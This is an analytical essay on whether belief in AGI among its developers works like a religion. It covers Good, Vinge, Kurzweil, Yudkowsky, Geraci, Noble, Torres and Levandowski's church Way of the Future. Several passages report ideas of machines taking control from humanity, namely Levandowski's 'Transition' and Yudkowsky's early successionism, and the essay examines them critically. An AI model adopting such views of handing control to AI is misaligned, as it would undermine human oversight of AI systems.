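# Quasi-religious and end-of-the-world beliefs about AGI among its developers

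## What is claimed about AGI developers and religion

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe it in religious terms, as a god, a demon, or the event that will save or end the human race. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein recounts that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church with the US tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Some critics conclude from cases like this that the race to build such systems is fundamentally a religious project. Some also worry that people who expect a paradise may take risks to reach it that an ordinary business would refuse.

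That conclusion bundles together three questions: whether the speakers are sincere, how common the belief is, and whether it changes what anyone does.

Someone who calls AI a god may be sincere, joking, or selling something. Epstein grants that many who imagine such scenarios may do so tongue in cheek. As a counterexample, he cites Lincoln Cannon, a leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism, a movement that joins Latter-day Saint belief to the hope of transforming human beings through technology. Cannon told him that the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological "singularity" are "the same thing". But Cannon runs a company that sells health supplements, so his example shows that literal belief exists somewhere near the industry, not how common it is among AI engineers. Anecdotes from closer to the industry have a similar limit. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion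 propelling the AI race?* (2026), the writer Ozy Brennan describes San Francisco Bay Area parties where half the guests think the other half "is driving humanity extinct". The account is vivid, but it covers one social circle and is little evidence of what engineers outside it believe.

A belief could be sincere and common among developers without affecting their decisions, if commercial rivalry would have led them to the same choices anyway. It would help to know whether the belief changes a leader's acceptable-risk threshold, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which that person would still go ahead.

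### Terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though companies define it differently. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together. The singularity is a predicted point at which AI improves itself so fast that human life changes in ways no one can forecast.

An eschatology is a doctrine of how the world or history ends and what follows. Millenarian belief is narrower. It expects a perfected order to replace the present one soon, on earth and for a whole group. The belief that AI will kill everybody, with nothing better to follow, is eschatological but not millenarian, and the belief that AGI will arrive by 2030 is neither on its own. "Quasi-religious" describes anything that resembles religion in language, ritual or function but makes no claim to the supernatural.

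### How the definition of religion decides the verdict

Substantive definitions of religion are based on what people believe in. The anthropologist Edward Tylor's minimal definition, from 1871, requires belief in spiritual beings, and later scholars also included impersonal realities such as karma and the Dao. Functional definitions are based on what belief does for people, such as giving them meaning, fellowship or an ultimate hope, whatever the object of that belief. The sociologist Émile Durkheim counted as a religion any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community, while the theologian Paul Tillich counted whatever dominant concern organises a person's values.

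The two approaches can classify the same case differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* explains. Atheistic Marxism and nationalism can count as religions by function but fail the substantive tests. A Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits believes in the supernatural, but by Durkheim's definition is practising magic rather than religion.

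Suppose an engineer expects superintelligence within ten years, has arranged her career around it, spends her evenings with people who expect the same, and hopes it will abolish death. Whether she counts as religious depends on the definition. Tylor's excludes her because she doesn't believe in spirits. A recent proposal by the philosopher Kevin Schilbrack also excludes her, because it holds that religion concerns things that are neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical, and a computer program written by engineers is a product of the empirical world. Tillich's definition makes her religious as soon as the concern dominates her values. Durkheim's does if shared practices bind her circle into a moral community. William James's definition (1902), belief in "an unseen order" to which people should harmoniously adjust themselves, could include or exclude her, since James never made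 clear why invisible orders made by humans fall outside it.

Even Levandowski fails the strict test. He told *Wired* that he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god that "makes lightning or causes hurricanes".

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, calls the outlook of Silicon Valley's AI builders a "secular religion". This is a claim about how the outlook functions, so an engineer does not refute it by denying that she believes in anything supernatural. But functional definitions of religion are easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists scholars who apply them to celebrity fandom, and warns that if such a definition finds religion everywhere, that universality is a product of the definition. Calling AGI a religion in this sense does not show that the forecast is false or that its holders are reckless. To judge either,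 it matters more how soon a person expects the end, whether she expects to survive it, and whether she thinks she can hasten it.

### From Good's argument to Kurzweil's dates

The expectation began as an argument among mathematicians. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In an early sketch of how this might happen, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending more to reach the level of a baby, and later of "the baby Newton". People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow.

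The famous version came in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. It runs as follows:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
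4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The opening steps are close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which assumes that the difficulty of improving a machine does not grow faster than the machines' intelligence. That assumption is open to doubt, but it is not supernatural. However, the paper opens with a claim about salvation that this argument does not establish: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

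Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, established "the Singularity" as the name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four possible routes: computers that "awake", networks that do so, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

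"The Coming Technological Singularity" already contains much of what now sounds religious in AGI talk. Vinge held that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because any government that forbade it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought human extinction was possible, and possibly not the worst outcome. He also pictured a universe full of "benevolent gods" and admitted that he might like to become one. Yet he wrote as a forecaster and described how his forecast could fail. The roboticist Hans Moravec, himself an enthusiast for machine successors, had estimated the brain's computing power. If the true figure were far higher, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off early in the 21st century, nothing would "wake up", and the Singularity might never come.

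The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership and gave it firmer dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that computers will pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. The religion scholar Robert Geraci reads Kurzweil as an apocalyptic writer. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that superintelligence and eternal life might arrive within a century, but thought them less likely than enthusiasts suppose and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. Kurzweil is almost certainly sincere. According to Epstein, he takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day to live long enough to see the machines arrive, which is better evidence of his belief than any public statement.

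### Yudkowsky's purpose in life, and his reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest example of how the forecast could become a reason to live. *Sites* (1996), a post he wrote to an internet mailing list in his late teens, announced an essay containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later he replied in a thread titled "Singularity-worship", so the comparison with religion is about as old as the movement.

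In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading Vinge two years earlier and thinking "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He wrote that he had given up assuming he would survive, and was willing to accept "a painful death" for himself, for those he loved and for everyone else. His question "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater" is an early statement of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. He added that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by the relevant probabilities "varying between 0% and 90%". If those probabilities include the probability of human extinction, as the context suggests, he was willing to accept at least a 90% risk of it.

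Behind this lay an argument, which Yudkowsky reconstructed about a decade later, from memory and with some pain, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose life has meaning with probability *p*. If it has none, all outcomes are worth zero and no choice matters. The expected gain from building a superintelligence is then

*p* × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

and the second term drops out, so one should act as though life has meaning. Humans have failed to discover what that meaning is. A superintelligence could, so people should build one, and quickly. Whoever objected that it might wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case the objection collapses too.

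Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this argument. The most important is that it assumes the gain would be positive. When he was younger, he assumed that any mind clever enough to work out the truth about right and wrong would have to follow it, so a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to make it good.

He acted on the belief by writing a manifesto, *The Singularitarian Principles*, and helping to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The manifesto defined a Singularitarian as a "friend, advocate, defender, and agent" of the Singularity, but it also accepted members who did not think the Singularity was something "to sing hosannas about". The New Statesman (2025) reports that the institute was founded with the goal of creating a transhuman AI.

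Yudkowsky later changed his mind, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he dates the change to around 2002, though he is unsure of the year. While working on a science-fiction story, he came to see intelligence as an engine that steers the future towards whatever goal it has. He concluded that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, and that his own 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species", turning everything within reach into computers with no programs to run. On his personal website, he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". He now argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and he wants the law to prevent anyone from building it.

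Yudkowsky's ultimate concern, in Tillich's sense, stayed much the same while the policy he drew from it reversed. This makes it hard to infer a person's appetite for risk just from the fact that their belief works like a religion. Yudkowsky also rejects the label. He answered no when the science journalist John Horgan asked whether he was religious in any way, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, describes Yudkowsky's outlook as a fundamental mistrust, close to the opposite of faith.

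Shane Legg, who would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind, drew a different lesson from the reversal. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he argued that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He concluded that a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to build AGI first, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

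### Why it matters in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of a few companies largely decide how fast to build these systems, and some of them came to the work through this history. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him "critical in the decision" to start the company, according to Religion News Service. Researchers who thought OpenAI focused too little on safety left and started its rival, Anthropic. If such people believe that paradise or doom is coming, and if those beliefs affect how much risk they will accept, the consequences fall on a public that never agreed to the risk. People also use the charge of fanaticism to attack their opponents. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had cited Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky insisted that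 "only law can prevent extinction", while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Scholarly comparison can show how closely talk of AGI follows the pattern of older apocalyptic texts, but not whether the speaker is sincere or the forecast is wrong, since an accurate warning of catastrophe would fit the pattern too. If its witnesses are reliable, a case report establishes that something happened once in one place. Executives make many public statements, but they make them with investors, regulators and recruits listening, so the statements are weak evidence of private belief. A teenager's mailing-list posts are better evidence of it. Insiders can get closer to what people believe in private, but their testimony depends on their memory and motives.

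Prevalence needs interviews and surveys, and these carry only as far as the sample resembles the people who actually build AI.

Formal argument can establish what risk a person should accept given certain hopes and values, but not whether anyone reasons that way. Psychological and historical studies can test whether belief in the end of the world is associated with risk-taking in other populations. Two psychological concepts are relevant to these studies: the emotional valence of the belief, which is how good or bad a person expects the end to be overall, and sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Applying the findings to a few dozen executives requires assuming that they hold for that group too. Recorded decisions, especially those in which safety and speed conflicted, are the most direct evidence of whether the beliefs affect behavior, although a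 decision to press ahead may look the same whether faith, rivalry or money motivated it.

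## Arguments from the study of religion that AGI belief is a faith

Scholars who call AGI belief a faith mean different things by it. Robert Geraci argues that it repeats the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. The historian David Noble argued that Western technology grew out of Christian hopes and that these hopes remain part of it. Émile Torres considers AGI belief a religion because of what it does for its believers. These claims require different evidence, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

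### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Geraci uses "Apocalyptic AI" to describe the outlook of a small group of popular science books, chiefly Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and two books by Ray Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci found that these books share three elements with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live there in. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, put a further element first, a universe split into two opposed halves.

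The ancient writers set good against evil, while the AI writers set mind against body, and with it machine against biology and software against hardware. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called the body a "bloody mess of organic matter". *Apocalyptic AI*, an essay in the newsletter The Convivial Society, takes the quotation from Noble.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares AI writers with ancient apocalyptic believers, who suffered under evil powers and expected God to overthrow them soon, by a plan already fixed. The AI writers complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and they promise release from the body. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. In this comparison, evolution replaces God as the guarantor of rescue. Kurzweil derives the coming transformation from a "Law of Accelerating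 Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggested that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be inherent in the laws of physics.

In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years, and then the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Geraci and Robinson see the influence of these two stages in the AI books. Moravec expects machines first to give people a life of "comfortable tribalism" on earth, and a "Mind Fire" of computation to spread across the universe later. Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter everywhere to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

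The last element is the glorified body. Ancient believers expected angelic bodies to replace their own, which they believed sin had tainted. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines, at first with robot bodies and eventually with no physical body at all. Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in such detail that the copy is as good as the original.

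These matches are much closer than the usual comparison of AI figures to prophets and heretics, because they involve specific doctrines such as resurrection and a two-stage end. Almost all the writers who reproduce these doctrines reject the God of the Bible. Not every author fits the pattern. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. The books also don't represent the whole field. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed such claims before.

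Geraci's best evidence that religion helps to shape these hopes is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, manufactured objects can have sacred power, as trees and rocks can, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In that setting, people could welcome a robot as a partner in this world without expecting it to help them escape to another. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on one country, and Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion.

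### Noble's thousand-year history

The parallels Geraci found could still be coincidental. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), Noble traces a historical link. He starts in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who taught that the mechanical arts were "man's links with the Divine" and that by cultivating them, people could recover some of the godlike knowledge Adam lost in the Fall. As Felix Stalder recounts in a review of the book, Noble follows this idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon, Isaac Newton and the Protestant engineers of America, and then into four modern projects: nuclear weapons, space flight, AI and genetic engineering. His evidence includes Buzz Aldrin, the second man on the Moon, who took communion there from a kit his pastor had given him.

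In his chapter on AI, Noble writes that researchers first wanted to copy human thought, then to surpass it, and finally to free an immortal mind that would be "reunited at last with its origin, the mind of God". He meant the religious claim literally. In a passage that The Convivial Society reproduces, he denied that he was calling technology "a new (secular) religion" and insisted that religion and technology had evolved together and never separated. People who cite Noble for the "secular religion" thesis are therefore using his history to support a conclusion he rejected.

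Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspects that Noble has cause and effect the wrong way round. In a *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* for Metanexus, he argues that people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they justified them in Christian terms to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. He notes that the horse collar and improved glass-making came before Joachim of Fiore, the medieval abbot who taught that knowledge would increase as the end approached. But Erigena wrote some three centuries before Joachim, so the dates damage Noble's case less than Barnes supposes. Barnes's stronger objection is that Noble quotes religious astronauts and biologists but gives no way to estimate what proportion of their colleagues shared their views.

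*Techno-Eschatology* (Gerrie, 2005) also objects to Noble's sample, which includes the optimists but omits Augustine, Calvin, the Mennonites and the twentieth century's religious critics of technology. Noble also doesn't make clear how the stated hopes of a few intellectuals became the unconscious faith of whole societies, or why that faith survived as religious observance declined. This gap matters less for AI because Moravec and Kurzweil published their hopes, but then their own words are the evidence, and the thousand years of history before them add little.

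### Torres's single faith

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). Torres now argues that these amount to one secular religion, which includes both sides of Silicon Valley's dispute over AI: "doomers", who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible, without regulation. Torres told Religion News Service that the two sides disagree mainly about timing, and that both want to spread an engineered successor civilisation through space. Torres says the faith offers immortality and an end to suffering, in "a heaven in the literal heavens", and likens the singularity to the Rapture and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead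 in the hope of reviving them, to resurrection.

In *Conjuring the End*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz also treats the camps as two sides of one "quasi-spiritual coin". She adds that belief in a coming machine god raises the value of companies that promise to build it. This partly competes with the explanation that AGI belief is a faith, because an investor can repeat the story for profit without believing it.

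Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, objects that Torres groups together people with different forecasts. Brennan says that Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and free of scarcity. Brennan does concede that these people resemble each other, joking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". The philosopher Seth Lazar calls TESCREAL "highly polemical" and says that it leaves out parts of the history of AI that do not fit the story.

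Torres seems to be right that many doomers and accelerationists hope for similar things in the very long run. But Yudkowsky wants the law to forbid superintelligence, while accelerationists want no law at all. Knowing only that a person belongs to Torres's secular religion is therefore not enough to guess which of these policies they support.

### Resemblance and truth

The truth of a forecast depends on the world, not on whether it sounds like a prophecy. If astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in ten years, their announcement would be true and would still have most of the marks of a prophecy: a date, a small group with special knowledge, and a call to change course before it is too late.

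Geraci accepts this. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he says that the religious content of these books deserves public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". Some of his readers go further and conclude that the religious content discredits the predictions. Torres has a particular reason not to draw that conclusion. Torres believes that any attempt to build the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction, which is also a forecast of the end of the world and should also be judged on its evidence.

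*Of God and the Machine* (1998) is a Los Angeles Times review of Noble. The reviewer found Noble largely persuasive and considered the motives behind AI research far-fetched, but not the research itself. The debate often confuses the two, even though engineers with far-fetched motives can still build a machine that works.

### Nuclear war and climate change as control cases

Scholars may also be picking the parallels after the fact. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted from a study of ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. Anyone who already knows the answer and has long texts on both sides to search will find some matches. One check is to see whether the same elements also fit dangers that rest on well-understood physics.

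| Element | Moravec and Kurzweil | Extinction by AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split world | Mind against body | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Sudden transformation | Expected soon | Expected soon | Possible at any time | Mostly gradual |
| Perfected new world | Yes | No | No | No |
| New bodies | Yes | No | No | No |

Geraci's scheme does better on this test than its critics might expect. It fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely and nuclear war badly, so it does not match everything. But it fits the forecast of extinction by AI almost as badly. Many people who fear extinction also hope for a technological paradise if things go well, but one can have that fear without the hope.

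The strict definition of "apocalypse" excludes the doomers, but a critic could use a looser one that includes them. Geraci and Robinson note that in popular speech the word covers any end of the world, including nuclear war and ecological disaster. The doomers are certainly apocalyptic in that sense, but so was anyone who warned of nuclear war in 1962, and those warnings were well founded because the weapons were real and the danger was serious.

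Noble's own chapter on the bomb, "Armageddon: Atomic Weapons", supports the same conclusion. Stalder judged it the weakest of the four on modern projects, perhaps because a programme planned under the pressure of war left little room for religious motives. Barnes wrote that it mainly shows that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, used religious imagery, but the imagery did not affect whether the bomb would explode.

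### The objection from origins

Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left the evangelical church of their childhood. That may well explain why some people are drawn to the AGI forecast, but it does not refute the forecast, because people can believe something true for a bad reason.

The objection applies to arguments from ancestry too. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind AI development to eugenics. The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns replies, in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and that statistics grew up alongside it. A connection that common cannot discredit AI in particular. Van Geuns also suggests that the pull that took Torres from conservative Christianity to denouncing AI is "of a piece with" the pull that AI's salesmen try to harness. An argument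 that discredits believers for longing for a better world would also discredit Torres, their best-known critic.

The origin of a belief does matter when someone would have held it whatever the evidence, because their confidence is then no sign that it is true. Kurzweil wants to live long enough to live forever, so his optimistic timelines carry little weight by themselves. His data on computer speed deserve more weight because anyone can check them.

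### Failed predictions as a reason for a low prior

The argument that holds up best against these objections is about track records. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci observes that "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true" and asks why anyone should believe the latest ones. This reference-class argument groups the AGI forecast with similar forecasts and uses their success rate as a starting probability, or prior. It doesn't depend on a theory of what religion is or on claims about anyone's motives.

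Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a number. If *n* predictions of a kind have failed and none has succeeded, the rule gives the next one a probability of

1 / (*n* + 2).

After 98 failures that is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. New evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the transformation is near) / (probability of the evidence if it is not).

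Suppose the transformation starts with a 1% probability of being near, and recent progress in AI is ten times as likely if it is near as if it is not. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If the progress is fifty times as likely, the probability is about a third. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a poor record calls for strong evidence and how such evidence can overcome it.

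The result depends heavily on which past predictions AI forecasts are compared with. Prophets who calculated dates from scripture shared a method that AI forecasters do not use, so a hundred of their failures are weaker evidence about AI than a hundred independent failures would be. Past predictions of human extinction are also a poor comparison, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one, though this problem does not apply to predictions of paradise. The fairest comparison is probably with earlier forecasts by AI enthusiasts. That record is poor as well. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge noted in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like his for thirty years.

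People who accept the forecast on technical grounds reply that they are extrapolating from measurements. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity, and most of its contributors thought a machine equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. According to Geraci, Kurzweil answers that such doubts assume linear progress when the actual growth is exponential, a claim anyone can test against data. The Gospel Coalition's *Silicon Valley Prophecy Conference* compares AI capability curves to the charts with which Hal Lindsey, an evangelical author popular in the 1970s, told believers where they stood on God's schedule. Both create urgency, but the capability curve can be checked against next year's systems.

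Geraci grants that measurable progress is better evidence than a religious vision. He doubts the extrapolation because resources run out and no exponential growth lasts forever. That is true, but the growth need only last long enough to produce AGI. His other doubt is weaker now than it was in 2018, when he pointed out that Kurzweil's team at Google was working on suggested replies to emails and that the leap from there to godlike machines was enormous. AI systems now write working software, and Kurzweil's prediction that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029 looks far less rash than it did then. The claim that such machines are "centuries away at the earliest" is also much harder to defend.

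Rapid progress in AI should raise the probability of an imminent singularity less than its speed alone might suggest, because it also fits a less dramatic outcome in which AI changes a great deal, as electricity did, without ending the world. The religion scholar Monique Scheer takes roughly this view of technology panics in general. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* reports that she thinks most new technologies prove to be "neither everything nor nothing". Recent progress is strong evidence that AI research hasn't stalled, but weaker evidence that AI will soon bring a singularity rather than changes like those electricity brought.

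The evidence also supports some parts of the forecast more than others. Better language models make AGI within a few decades more likely, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a person could survive being copied into a computer or whether anyone could resurrect the dead. The low prior from failed prophecies should therefore count most against the promises of paradise, which also fit Geraci's scheme best. The claim that very capable machines are coming and could be dangerous has to be judged on technical evidence.

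### Van Geuns on "secular religion" as an accusation

Van Geuns objects to how Torres uses the phrase "secular religion", though she does not want scholars to drop it. Torres uses it to accuse people who claim to follow science of being secretly in the grip of a faith. Scholars of religion, van Geuns writes, soon learn that a commitment to rescuing dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals". She thinks the phrase should be "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that shows scholars where to look.

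Van Geuns looks for the moment when one age gives way to the next. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", announced in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". To present science as religion's heir, he had to assume that religion once had the authority he wanted for science. Van Geuns finds a similar move in the essays of AI executives. Sam Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, which treats everything they made as preparation for AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI will take humanity where it "was already headed", only faster. She argues that both stories of destiny hide a transfer of ownership. Companies train models on the writing and images that humanity holds in common, then sell access to the result by subscription.

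This reading fits today's executives better than Geraci's four elements do, since nothing in the passages van Geuns quotes from Altman or Amodei requires a new body or a war between mind and flesh. It also lets people ask what a company gains when the public accepts that its product is the next stage of history, which they can investigate without first agreeing on a definition of religion. But van Geuns works from published manifestos, much as Geraci worked from popular books. Her method can show what story the executives tell, but not whether they or their engineers believe it.

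## Way of the Future, the church founded to worship an AI

Anthony Levandowski left a fuller record than the published essays Van Geuns had to work from, because he set up his church, Way of the Future, as a non-profit corporation, which had to file papers with the government. Few if any senior engineers have put their names to plainer language of worship than he did in those papers, which also show that the church did little.

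### The record from 2015 to 2023

Levandowski became known for his work on self-driving cars. In 2009 he co-founded the Google programme that became Waymo, and Google paid him more than $120 million in incentives. He left in 2016 to start Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber soon bought for $680 million. This was serious AI engineering, but self-driving vehicles are much narrower systems than an AGI would be.

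He registered the church while he still worked at Google. Dezeen dates the California filing to September 2015 and reports that it names him as chief executive and president. The stated mission was "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through "understanding and worship of the Godhead". The word "worship" is his own, since Epstein reports that he also used it with the US tax authorities.

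Almost nothing followed for more than a year. At the start of 2017, according to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, the church had no place of worship, liturgy or website. That February, Google sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May, Uber threatened to fire him if he did not cooperate in the case. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, under which he would stay in charge until he resigned or died. Uber fired him later that month.

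The public learned of the church in September 2017, when *Wired* found its state filings. While reporting *Deus ex machina*, Solon (2017) asked the church for details but got no reply. By November, however, Levandowski had explained his beliefs in an interview with *Wired*.

Some sources date the church to 2015, when it was incorporated, and others to 2017, when it acquired bylaws, money and publicity. The first tax return adds to the confusion because it covers 2015, but the church's accountant did not file it until 31 October 2017, according to the copy on Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of US non-profits.

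Accounts also differ on when the church closed. State and federal records show that it was formally dissolved at the end of 2020, after a process that began that June, as TechCrunch reported in an article excerpted on Slashdot. Epstein dates the closure to February 2021, when the news came out. The Revealer places it after Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski on 20 January 2021 and spared him an 18-month prison sentence for stealing trade secrets. The records show that this order is wrong, since he started winding up the church seven months before the pardon.

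He gave the church's entire balance, $175,172, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, and told TechCrunch that he had been considering closing the church long before then. Siviq's summary of the 2020 return shows the balance falling to zero but only $33,674 in expenses, and the difference remains unexplained.

In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was restarting the church under the same name. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* (2023) reports his claim that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI.

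### Levandowski's doctrine

In 2017 Levandowski justified the word "god" by saying that people have no better name for something so much smarter than themselves. In 2023 he gave Bloomberg a somewhat different reason, which was that engineers were now creating things that "can see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might help and guide people as a god would. This is close to the traditional attributes of omniscience and omnipresence, but it includes goodness only as a possibility. If "god" only means something with vast abilities, the label is harmless but gives nobody a reason to worship. Believers usually worship God because they think he is good and made them, but people would have made this god themselves and could not be sure that it was good.

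*Želite li biti kućni ljubimac ili stoka?*, an article on the Croatian news site 24sata, explains Levandowski's argument about who should run the planet. Its title repeats a question he asked people, whether they would rather be a pet or livestock. Pets get food, protection and medical care, while farmers raise livestock for use, but in both cases the cleverer species decides. If something far cleverer than people appears, it will presumably decide what happens to them, and they will be able to influence only how it treats them. Levandowski hoped that it would regard people as "beloved elders" and look after them. He called the handover of control the "Transition", and the church was meant to keep it peaceful.

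Levandowski argues from prudence. He mostly treats machine rule as unavoidable and asks how to come out of it well, whereas some writers welcome it as good in itself. His argument therefore depends on whether machine rule is unavoidable. If governments can stop anyone from building such a machine, as Yudkowsky now wants them to, nobody has to choose between being a pet and being livestock. The comparison also assumes that a machine would treat people better for having welcomed it. People do prefer friendly dogs to ones that bite, but they slaughter cattle even when the cattle are docile.

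The forum post *ex google exec is starting his own a i church* quotes the church's website as proposing a "peaceful and respectful transition" of control from people to "people + 'machines'". Sharing control is much less extreme than surrendering it, and Levandowski does not seem to have decided which he meant.

He also told *Wired* that people should raise the machine as they would a child they knew to be gifted. Parents cannot control such a child forever, but they can influence what sort of adult it becomes. Way of the Future was therefore supposed to carry out research and fund projects that would help make AI benevolent. Levandowski was more cautious here than the young Yudkowsky, who had expected goodness to come with intelligence. The advice by itself would not sound out of place at an AI safety conference. But it fits badly with worship, because worshippers take their values from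 their god, and people have no reason to defer to a machine while they still have to teach it values.

The anthropologist Webb Keane was more troubled by the threat in the doctrine. He told The Revealer that Levandowski had made himself the AI god's messenger, equating his own voice with the god's. Levandowski had also hinted that how people were treated after the handover might depend on whether they followed him. Keane considers it a worrying sign when a group attaches punishment to what people do or fail to do.

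A harsher version of the same threat, a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, had already circulated on LessWrong, the internet forum that Yudkowsky founded. In it, a future superintelligence tortures everyone who heard that it might exist but did not help to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and, according to Epstein, said it had done psychological damage to some readers. Epstein considers the Basilisk more influential than Way of the Future, but sees the church as the more formal attempt to organise a community around fear of an all-powerful AI. Levandowski's doctrine offers a reward, but both give people a selfish reason to help create such an AI.

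### Members, money and influence

There is very little evidence that anyone ever worshipped at Way of the Future. In the church's tax return for 2015, the accountant wrote that there had been "no charitable activities". The return names three unpaid officers, all at one address in Walnut Creek, California. Levandowski, the "dean", is listed as working five hours a week for the church, and the other two as working three each. One of them, listed as treasurer and chief executive, was Lior Ron, who had founded Otto with Levandowski. When a reporter asked Ron about his role in October 2017, he said it was news to him. If that is true, the hours on the form are probably nominal.

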